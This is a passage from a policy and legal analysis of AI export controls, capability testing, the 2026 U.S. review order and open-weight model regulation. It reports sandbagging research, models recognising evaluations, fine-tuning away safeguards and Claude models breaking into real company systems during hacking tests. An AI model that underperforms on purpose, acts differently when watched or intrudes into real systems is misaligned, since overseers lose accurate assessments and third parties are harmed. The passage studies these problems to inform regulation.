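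The article describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute and an expert who used to classify items under the ITAR asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several kinds of weapons, without using jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. Nobody built the items to check the answers, and the institute has kept the categories secret, so the test shows that the problem exists but doesn't measure its size.

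Suppose an engineer in São Paulo makes bicycle parts on a five-axis milling machine precise enough to fall under ECCN 2B001. She asks an American chatbot why the coolant pump is noisy. The answer needs no license because it concerns only maintenance, which is one of six activities that the EAR's definition of "use" requires together. She then asks how such machines hold their position while cutting. The chatbot's explanation is standard textbook material, so the exclusion for published information applies.

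Her third question is how to correct the positioning errors of a machine she wants to build herself, so that it reaches the listed precision. If the chatbot gives her a workable method that nobody has published, the answer is probably development technology under entry 2E001, and sending it to Brazil would generally require a license or a license exception. A Canadian in Canada could receive the same answer without either. The engineer has done nothing suspicious, and she has no reason to think that her third question differs legally from her first.

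Developers can argue that models learn mostly from public text, so their answers are public too. Just Security replies that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that appears in none of its sources, and that an answer to one customer is not a publication. The ITAR's exclusion for public information is also narrower than the EAR's, because it covers only information released through certain channels, such as bookstores and libraries. Just Security's reply is convincing when a model produces a new design. It is weaker when an answer only saves an engineer a few hours of library research, as most answers about listed items probably do.

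The engineer cannot be the exporter, because she receives the information. Just Security calls the company that developed and runs the model the most defensible choice, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. The government can impose civil penalties without proving intent, so a company could be liable even if a customer tricked its model into answering.

### Checking a billion answers

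Export rules are written for exporters that know what they are sending and to whom. A machine tool company can have a lawyer spend a day reviewing one set of drawings for one buyer, but a chatbot provider would have to classify each answer as the model writes it, check whether anyone has published the same information, and establish the customer's nationality and location, which customers can misstate.

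Even a very good filter would raise mostly false alarms. Assume that a provider answers a billion requests a day and that one answer in a million, or 1,000 a day, contains controlled information. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise about a million alarms a day, of which 990 would be correct. If each alarm took an expert an hour to check, the provider would need about 125,000 experts working eight hours a day.

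The provider could block every flagged answer. Most customers would hardly notice losing one answer in a thousand, but the blocked answers would mainly be ones that engineers and scientists needed, because their ordinary questions look most like the forbidden ones. Just Security also doubts that current systems can make these legal distinctions reliably. It recommends that agencies focus on the most sensitive fields, accept that no filter is perfect, and consider what foreign models can already do.

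The problem is easier to manage inside a developer's offices. Foreign employees may use unreleased models that lack the public version's safeguards, and an answer that gives one of them controlled information could be a deemed export. Universities and defense contractors already handle this risk with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, training and logs of who used what. Developers can do the same because they know who their employees are.

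### Help with weapons is already illegal

Some uses of a model are illegal even if its answers contain no controlled information. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the "catch-all" rules that cover such uses when GPT-4 was new. For more than 30 years, the EAR have required a license to export any American item if the exporter knows it will help someone make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. A company would need a license to send model weights to a missile program, even though no control list entry covers the weights.

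Section 744.6 restricts Americans even when they export nothing. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Certain End Use and End User Controls* (2021) gives contracts, services and employment as examples of what the section covers. The section applies even if the model is foreign or free to download. The ITAR similarly require Americans to get authorization before helping foreigners develop, produce or use weapons.

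In December 2022 Congress let BIS extend its restrictions on Americans' activities to cover support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service". CSET suggested that this power could be useful if officials could not define a technical threshold for dangerous AI. It also argued that such rules avoid First Amendment problems because they restrict an activity rather than information. That is less certain for a chatbot, because the activity consists of supplying information.

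The main weakness of the catch-all rules is that they depend on what the provider knows. If Anthropic's staff read a flagged conversation and see that a customer is designing a missile, they have to stop serving him. But a careful customer splits the work into innocent-looking questions and never mentions the missile, so the provider doesn't know about it and the rule gives it no reason to refuse.

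### How a test could trigger a license

A control based on abilities doesn't require anyone to guess a customer's intentions. The ENFORCE Act of 2024, an early attempt, would have let BIS require export licenses for AI systems that showed "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, or that someone could foreseeably modify to do so. Cremean objected that this could cover face recognition, which both airports and armies use. The bill also covered systems with "technical similarity" to risky ones, so a developer might have needed a license for a model that had never done anything dangerous.

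A narrower rule would base the license requirement on a specific test. For hacking, an official could let the model attack a simulated company network a fixed number of times and require a license if it succeeded more often than the rule allowed. Biology is harder to test because nobody can responsibly check whether a model helps people make a real weapon. Testers instead ask the model questions about laboratory work, or measure whether beginners do better at harmless experiments with its help.

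The rule also has to specify whether the model is tested with its safeguards on or off. Testing with them off shows what someone could do with stolen weights or a complete jailbreak, while testing with them on shows what ordinary customers can do. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so they would get the same result with safeguards off but could get very different results with them on. A rule about exporting weights should use the test with safeguards off. For a hosted model, a regulator needs both tests, because the difference between the results shows how much the safeguards limit what customers can do.

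### How reliable are the tests?

A test with few attempts can misclassify a model by chance. Suppose a model needs a license if it completes at least three of ten attacks on the simulated network. A model that succeeds 20% of the time in the long run would still reach three successes in about a third of such tests. A more dangerous model that succeeds 40% of the time would fall short in about a sixth of them. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 30, each mistake would happen less than 2% of the time. The British and American institutes gave Kimi K3 only ten attempts. At the rental prices assumed earlier, 100 would have cost around $12,000, which a regulator could easily afford.

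More attempts do not help if the test measures the wrong thing. For their *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Jasper Götting and colleagues gave virologists and models difficult questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 answered 44% correctly, while the experts averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialties. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory work related to making viruses. About 5% of those with access to models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet. The models in that trial are now well out of date, and today's may help much more. Still, a regulator who relied on the questions alone would have overestimated the danger in 2025.

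Testers can also underestimate what a model can do. Someone may find a better way to use it months after the test, for example by giving it new tools or more time to work. A passing result therefore becomes less reliable with age, even if the model doesn't change.

Some models can distinguish tests from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means no mistakes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at it. Recognizing tests matters most when the test measures behavior, such as whether a model refuses a harmful request, because the model may refuse only when it detects a test. A test of ability still works if the model performs as well as it can.

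A model's test scores may understate its abilities, however. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. Both did so while keeping their scores on ordinary questions. A developer could do the same to avoid a license. Testers can partly counter this with extra training. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, and found that training on a few good examples often restored it. To use this method, a regulator would need permission to retrain the model as well as ordinary access to it.

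Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, which has already caused harm. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they discounted the evidence that the systems were real. A government that tests models for hacking ability will need to isolate its tests better.

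Tests are still useful despite these problems. A model that completes most of its attacks on a network is clearly good at hacking, even if its exact success rate is uncertain. Failure is weaker evidence that a model can't hack, because the tester may have missed something or the model may have performed below its ability. Regulators should therefore be quicker to act on a dangerous result than to accept a harmless one as proof of safety.

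### The executive order of June 2026

The American government set up a system of this kind ten days before it restricted Fable and Mythos. In May, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett had compared a possible security review to the approval of new drugs (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). President Trump then canceled a signing ceremony for an executive order because he disliked the text, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. On June 2 he signed a version that made the review voluntary.

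The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only hacking, although Hassett's comparison suggested something broader. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads a classified test of models' abilities and decides which of them are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can also help choose those partners. The order sets no date for public release, although news reports often described the access as coming 30 days before it.

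The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details. They finished in early August, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked a month later for the framework to be published, and that open-source developers had been largely left out of the preview. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns which models it covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

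It makes sense to keep the test tasks secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to fail them, much as Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the published performance thresholds. But the government could still publish the procedure. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a public screen based on computing power or abilities, so that developers at least know whether the review applies to them.

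The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so outside experts have no chance to catch an error. The article proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers for money. The government would still make the final decision. The article also calls for published criteria for trusted partners, who get a commercial advantage and a chance to fix their systems early.

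Critics on both the right and the left call the result a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made this criticism in June, after the Fable shutdown and the restrictions on GPT-5.6. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, made it later, after the agencies had finished the framework. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and nobody has shown that the framework forces a developer to wait. But after the events of June, developers have good reason to treat a request as an order. An ordinary license would protect them better, because it would come with known criteria and usually a way to appeal.

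### A power to block, or smaller steps

Anthropic's chief executive published *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) on June 10, two days before Commerce restricted the company's models. The essay compared advanced models to airplanes and called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government power to block or reverse the release of models that failed. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) noted that these proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

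A framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay gives the details. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Independent evaluators would review the developers' reports and could publish their disagreements. An agency could act if a developer skipped the evaluation, gave the evaluator too little time or access, or deployed a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court for each remedy and could not act on its own assessment of the risk.

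These limits answer the objection about political discretion fairly well, but they depend heavily on the evaluators. Anthropic admits that a mature market of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Developers could also choose the most lenient evaluator, so the framework suggests having the government rate evaluators and assign the best of them at random. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator could not block a release, so the question of a veto does not arise, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

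Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, thinks the main problem was that the government had no option between doing nothing and shutting models down. He wants Congress to create an agency around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, that would match its response to the problem. A narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring. A model that gave attackers moderate help could stay available with narrower access and more logging. If people could get around the safeguards on a highly dangerous ability, the agency would impose temporary restrictions. It would use an emergency order only if the threat was acute.

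| | Executive order | Anthropic's framework | Rasser's agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | NSA, with a classified test | Developer and an independent evaluator | New agency and accredited outside evaluators |
| Dangers | Hacking | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that worsens these | Security risks in general |
| When | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | At least every six months, and at major releases | 30 days before release, or within 72 hours in an emergency |
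| After a bad result | Nothing mandatory | Fines, a ban on further releases, or limits on existing models in extreme cases | Anything from a patch to an emergency order |
| New law needed | No | Yes | Yes |

Under Rasser's system, the Fable jailbreak would probably have led to a patch, which is how Anthropic eventually solved the problem. His deadlines offer less protection than they appear to, because the agency would have 30 days to justify a temporary order in writing, and the June shutdown lasted only 18 days. The main protection would come from starting with a milder measure.

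A review within 72 hours is realistic only if the agency already knows the model. Rasser proposes that the agency check one specific claim against results from the earlier review. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that a properly equipped center would need $84 million a year, which is little compared with the damage a wrong decision about a leading model could do.

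### Is release too late?

Developers use a model internally before they ask to release it, and by then a spy may already have stolen the weights. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who warned that commercial pressure could rush pre-release tests. She suggested instead assessing the most capable models inside each company every quarter. This would find dangerous abilities earlier without delaying a launch. Anthropic's six-monthly reports would also cover riskier internal models, but a developer may release several models in six months.

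Others object to restricting access at all. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that limits help only briefly, until other developers catch up, while giving a few companies and agencies power over everyone else. It favors fixing software faster instead, and criticizes the administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the cybersecurity agency CISA. Faster repairs are needed, but they are also the best reason for a short restriction, because a hospital can use the months before attackers get a similar model to repair its systems. If nobody pays for the repairs, the restriction achieves much less.

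The danger of political abuse is harder to answer. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the administration's approach as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuses it to the other party's. Rasser replies that such abuse is easier under the present arrangement, in which an executive who can call a minister can start a shutdown. He is right, but fixed terms and written findings would protect an agency only as long as a president and Congress respected them.

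Despite these objections, an ability test has a large advantage over the other controls. It could leave translation tools, tax chatbots and most older models alone, and restrict a small, cheaply trained model if it turned out to be dangerous. It could also lead to conditions on the dangerous use, such as extra filters for hacking requests, without cutting anyone off from the model's other uses.

### Would a domestic license work better?

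For dangers that any customer could cause, a domestic license works better than an export rule, which restricts a model according to who the customer is and where they are. June's order did not forbid a criminal in Ohio to use Fable, even though he can use the same hacking tool as a criminal in Minsk. A domestic license would put the same conditions on both, so providers would not have to check anyone's nationality. A hospital in Denmark could keep the service if the safeguards were good enough for an American hospital.

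Controls based on what a model can do or produce would do less to preserve an advantage over China. A model could pass every safety test and still help engineers at a Chinese missile company work faster. Stopping that requires a rule about the customer. The catch-all rules or sanctions can target the company without restricting every foreigner. The two kinds of control can work together, since a developer could be licensed to release its model generally and still be forbidden to serve particular organizations.

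Rasser also expects a mandatory review to help exports. Much of it could run alongside the developer's own tests, and customers abroad might trust a model that had passed. He cites as a precedent FedRAMP, a shared security standard that helped federal agencies adopt cloud services. This is plausible for banks and ministries, which already ask suppliers for certificates. Ordinary programmers would probably care more about price and reliability.

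The government cannot create a mandatory system by executive order alone. It would need an existing law or a new one from Congress, according to a second Just Security article. The Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the president's emergency tariffs makes it riskier to stretch the meaning of an old law. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over Fable relied on the same principle, that Congress must clearly authorize decisions of great importance.

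Even a new law could face a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that restricting access to a model through an API would be a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts rarely allow prior restraints, and when they do, they usually require clear standards and a quick decision by a judge. Rasser's deadlines and court review would help a licensing law survive such a challenge, but a secret threshold would make it harder to defend. The same objection applies to an export license for chatbot answers, so it is not a reason to prefer the export rule.

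Several bills would move in this direction. Tech Policy Press mentions the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require audits and security tests of the most advanced systems, and another bill on reporting serious incidents. So far, though, the House has passed only the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' access to a model but not access by criminals in the United States.

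## Can models whose weights are published be controlled?

The provider of a hosted model can respond to a bad test result by adding filters or cutting off customers. The developer of an open-weight model loses that option once it publishes the weights, because it cannot recall the copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also get around the built-in safeguards by training the model a little further.

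This extra training can take very little computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 experiment by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues in which ten harmful examples were enough to break a model's safety training. If each example had 500 tokens and the model went through them five times, it would train on 25,000 tokens. For a model with seven billion weights, that would take 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 25,000, or about 10^15 operations, which an H100 can do in a few seconds.

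Larger models cost more to alter, but not much more. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint report that put the cost at a few thousand dollars for the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.AI. According to the report, an American developer found in September that this model could build complete software attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu is on the Entity List, which restricts what others may send to the company, but anyone may still download its models.

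Criminals already appear to be using models with published weights. The report describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a free Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

### The exclusion for published items

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough, and the provision does not require permission first. An American who emails a copy of Kimi K3 to a company in Shanghai therefore needs no license from BIS for the file. She could still break the law by helping a weapons program use it, because section 744.6 covers such help.

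The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licenses for Chinese open-weight models require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This requirement limits use rather than copying, so the weights probably still count as published. A developer that barred users from sharing the weights would have a weaker claim to the exclusion.

BIS has made two exceptions to section 734.7. One, left over from the disputes of the 1990s, keeps some encryption software under control. The other keeps files for making firearms subject to the EAR if someone posts them online in a form ready for a computer-controlled machine. BIS could try to add a third exception for the weights of dangerous models, though it chose to exempt all published weights in its January 2025 rule. The firearms exception is the closer precedent, since people use both weights and gun files by loading them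 into a machine, but it is discouraging because copies of gun files still circulate online.

### What a government can do before publication

A developer's weights are subject to the EAR until it publishes them. BIS could try to stop a release by sending the developer an "is informed" letter, but its legal case would be weak. BIS has defined posting a file online as an export only for encryption software, and the weights leave its jurisdiction as soon as the public can download them. A developer that had planned to publish all along could also invoke the exclusion for fundamental research.

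A license requirement would be awkward even if BIS had clear authority to impose one. Just Security objects that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them. A developer cannot publish a model's weights in Canada and withhold them from China. Developers can only publish to everyone or not publish, because even a release limited to approved researchers can leak, as Meta's first LLaMA model did.

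A government could instead require a test before publication. Testers would have to switch off the safeguards and train the model further, as an attacker would. OpenAI did this voluntarily before it published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and published both models after finding that the result was still weaker than o3, a closed model it already sold.

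Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still lacked knowledge of the subject after further training on 300 million tokens of such texts, far more than the ten examples in Qi's experiment. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt. The method would also work badly for hacking, since repairing software requires much of the knowledge that an attacker needs.

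A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after releasing the model. The British and American institutes published their assessment four days before the weights were due, so both governments knew roughly what the model could do while Moonshot still had the only copy. But neither government had any authority over Moonshot.

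The United States has authority over its own developers but has not used it for this purpose. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* criticizes the apparent exemption of open-weight models from the voluntary federal review and argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks before release. The exemption seems backward, because a mistake about an open model is harder to correct than one about a hosted model, which makes review before release more valuable.

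### The rise and retreat of encryption controls

The U.S. government has tried to stop the spread of software before. Until 1996 the State Department licensed exports of strong encryption as it did exports of weapons. American companies could generally export mass-market programs only with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one by trying them on about 120 computers.

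Much stronger encryption was already available outside the United States. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The government did not restrict the export of printed books, so his supporters later published the source code in books and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages to recreate the program. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

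American software companies complained that they were losing sales to these competitors. President Clinton moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's control list in late 1996, and in January 2000 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. That October, BIS dropped a 30-day wait for encryption exports to the European Union and eight other countries (Federal Register, 2000). It now requires notice for published source code only if the encryption is nonstandard. BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* gives free apps posted online as a common example of what the regulations don't cover.

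Three lawsuits challenged the controls on free speech grounds.

| Case | What the plaintiff wanted to share | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn v. Department of State* (1996) | A disk of encryption source code that the government had already let him export as a printed book | A district judge upheld the restriction. Even if the code was speech, the government was regulating what the disk could do, not the ideas on it. | An appeals court sent the case back after the rules changed |
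| *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) | An encryption program called Snuffle | An appeals panel held that the source code was speech and that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint | The court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before it could |
| *Junger v. Daley* (2000) | Encryption source code for a law professor's website | An appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may restrict it because of what it does if the restriction serves a substantial interest and addresses a real harm | The case went back to a lower court under the new rules |

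Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle. According to an essay in Lawfare, the State Department refused to let him share the program or his academic paper about it. He had won in a district court before the appeals panel ruled.

EFF, the digital rights group that supported Bernstein's case, says its challenge helped establish the principle that "code is speech". Courts have accepted the principle, but it protects code less than the phrase implies. Of the three cases, only *Junger* remains an appeals court precedent, and it binds federal courts in four states. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

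The history of encryption is a reasonable guide to how published weights will spread, but the two differ in practice. A single mathematician could write a strong encryption program, while a model like Kimi K3 takes thousands of chips to train, so a government has far fewer developers to supervise, at least within its own borders. An encryption method can also remain useful for decades, while most models are obsolete within a year or two. Even a short delay therefore keeps a model's dangerous ability out of general circulation for a larger share of the time it matters.

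### Are weights speech?

In the encryption cases, the judges who protected source code reasoned that programmers read and write it to exchange ideas. People don't use a model's weights that way, since they are just numbers and there can be 2.8 trillion of them. Mark and Scher therefore think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on sending weights would target the dangerous abilities they provide. Courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions on source code, even though it expresses far more than weights do.

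Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to be "pure speech" themselves. If so, a court would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrow and serves a compelling interest. EFF makes a different argument, that people need access to AI tools to express themselves.

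The case against treating weights as speech is stronger. A developer chooses how its model should answer, and a judge might compare those choices to an editor's, but the developer can explain them in a paper without releasing the weights. EFF's argument concerns users more than developers, and it is somewhat weaker if users can still get the same help from a hosted model.

A license requirement could still raise First Amendment problems. Mark and Scher consider a limit on open release a prior restraint, just like a limit on access through an API. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless. That seems prudent, because if Congress left the protections out and a court later decided that weights were speech, the court might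 strike down the whole system just as the government was trying to stop a dangerous release.

The usual standard for such protections comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either allow the film or go to court. There, the censor bears the burden of proof, and the court must decide promptly. The *Bernstein* panel found that the encryption rules lacked these protections.

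Deadlines are riskier for weights than for films because a developer cannot recall a model it published once the deadline passed, whereas a theater can stop showing a film if the government wins later. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a judge extend the ban for a few weeks if the government presents specific evidence of severe danger, such as test results.

### How widely companies use open-weight models

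Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models. OpenRouter is a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one account. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Chinese models also lead the usage rankings on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

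OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market, because big companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its figures also measure tokens rather than spending. If Chinese models cost a tenth as much per token as the others, 61% of tokens would be only about 14% of spending. Still, the figures show that programmers who can easily switch between models now send much of their work to Chinese ones.

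The House committees looked at three American companies in more detail. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarize about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operation. It estimated that one of them would take six months to replace because its engineers had built it into a larger system.

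The third company, Anysphere, makes the programming tool Cursor. It built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. In response to the lawmakers' concerns, Airbnb said its AI work ran overwhelmingly on American models. Both of Airbnb's statements can be true, since a large company may use dozens of models and use the cheap ones for the most repetitive work.

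### Did the Fable shutdown push customers to Chinese models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that controls on American models lead foreign customers to look for alternatives, and that the most available are open Chinese models. They cite three announcements made just after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised its new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

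Developers cannot train a leading model overnight, so the shutdown could have affected only the timing and marketing of the first two. The growth on OpenRouter also began long before June 2026. Comparing usage just before and just after the shutdown would give better evidence, but Graylin and Rosenwasser do not make that comparison.

Airbnb and DoorDash, both American companies, adopted Chinese models even though they had little reason to fear that Washington would treat them as foreign customers. The House committees attribute this to the models' low cost, easy customization and performance close to the frontier. Price and flexibility would probably have attracted many foreign companies too, even if Commerce had never written to Anthropic.

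Fear of losing access is a more convincing explanation for governments, banks and hospitals abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge for countries without a leading developer of their own. A ministry can keep paying for Claude and store a Chinese model as a backup. The backup would not appear in any usage statistics until the next shutdown. They consider this hedge more capable than people commonly assume but also more exposed to politics. China may itself restrict future releases, though a ministry would still have the copy it had already downloaded.

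So the June order probably strengthened a movement already under way for other reasons. The same concern would be more serious if the United States restricted its own open-weight models. A second article in Just Security argues that shutting down their development would not affect Chinese progress and would steer governments, universities and small companies toward Chinese models. This is plausible because the House committees found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. The committees want a national effort to build one, and requiring an export license for weights would work against that effort.

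### Moving the control to the hardware

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues for regulating the chips that run models rather than the spread of model weights. Most countries cannot train an advanced model, and only 39 host public cloud data centers. For the rest, a downloaded model is one of the few ways to have AI that no foreign provider can switch off. According to the paper, if governments restrict such models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unauthorized tools and foreign providers, where regulators see less of what they do.

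The paper therefore proposes letting weights circulate and building checks into the chips. In a method called attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a report about the software it is running, and someone else can verify the signature. A chip without a valid report could be restricted to a limited amount of computation. The paper also calls for an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

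The paper acknowledges the main objection, that people can already run many models on hardware they own. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run "quantized" models, which use fewer digits for each weight to save memory. At four bits each, 30 billion weights take up 15 gigabytes and fit on a gaming graphics card. No regulator could add attestation to the millions of such cards already in people's homes.

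Kimi K3 is much harder to run. Even at four bits per weight, it needs at least 18 H100s, which a criminal could rent for about $36 an hour at the price assumed earlier. A data center operator could watch for rentals of this size, so hardware controls have a real chance of working on the largest open-weight models. But they may stop working for any given ability once smaller models acquire it. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a single gaming card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier on several tests.

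A chip would also need a way to identify which computations to block. Regulators could give it the digital fingerprints of forbidden models, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. If they listed permitted models instead, anyone who adapted a model, including students, would need approval. A limit on computation would stop large training runs but not the few seconds of training needed to remove a small model's safeguards.

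Hardware controls work better before publication, when a developer needs thousands of chips for training. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. But even a successful control on training chips has limits. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), open models reduce the computing power that companies need to use AI, so Chinese factories can benefit from AI and collect valuable data without the most advanced chips.

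### Blocking American exports or barring Chinese models

An American export control cannot restrict a model that a Chinese company develops and publishes in China. Most of the measures that Washington has discussed since July 2026 would instead limit Americans' use of Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", and an essay in Lawfare also mentions efforts to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

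A domestic ban on Chinese models could protect American companies from becoming dependent on Chinese developers and from hidden flaws in the models. It would not stop a hacker in Minsk from attacking an American hospital with a model he had already downloaded. An export control on American weights might keep him from getting an American model, but he could still use a Chinese one. Neither measure addresses the main danger of published weights, which is that anyone, anywhere, can misuse them.

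A ban would also raise a different free speech question. Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in China, but the Supreme Court recognized in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In January 2025 the court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, mainly because of the data the app collected on Americans. That reason is weaker here because, as the House committees accept, running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The government would have to rely on other dangers, such as differences in how these models behave, which the committees warn that ordinary tests may miss.

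The two chairmen recommend restrictions narrower than a general ban. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists their proposals, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The government has more freedom to set conditions for its own suppliers than for the public, so these rules would be easier to defend in court than a general ban.

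Controls on published models would be difficult to enforce. A company can download a model once, adapt it and sell it under a new name inside another product. Customs officers can stop a Chinese car at a port, but not a downloaded file. Auditors cannot simply look for payments either, because there may be none. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had never paid a Chinese developer.

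## How do other governments control AI exports, and how do they answer American controls?

Since October 16, 2026, Chinese developers have had to register with their government before licensing certain AI technology to foreign companies. Beijing has also proposed adding very large models to its list of restricted exports, while Washington has removed model weights from its own. European and Japanese law can also cover software and know-how, but they define an export differently from American law.

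### The European Union

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) gives all 27 members one control list, called Annex I, and leaves licensing to national authorities. Under the regulation, sending software or technology electronically to someone outside the EU is an export, and so is making it available there in electronic form. ICTRecht's *Export ban on Mythos and Fable 5*, an article from a Dutch legal consultancy, gives the example of someone abroad who receives a login for a European server that holds a controlled item. Under EU rules, the export happens when she receives the login, even if she never opens the file. BIS treats such potential access as an export only for encryption software.

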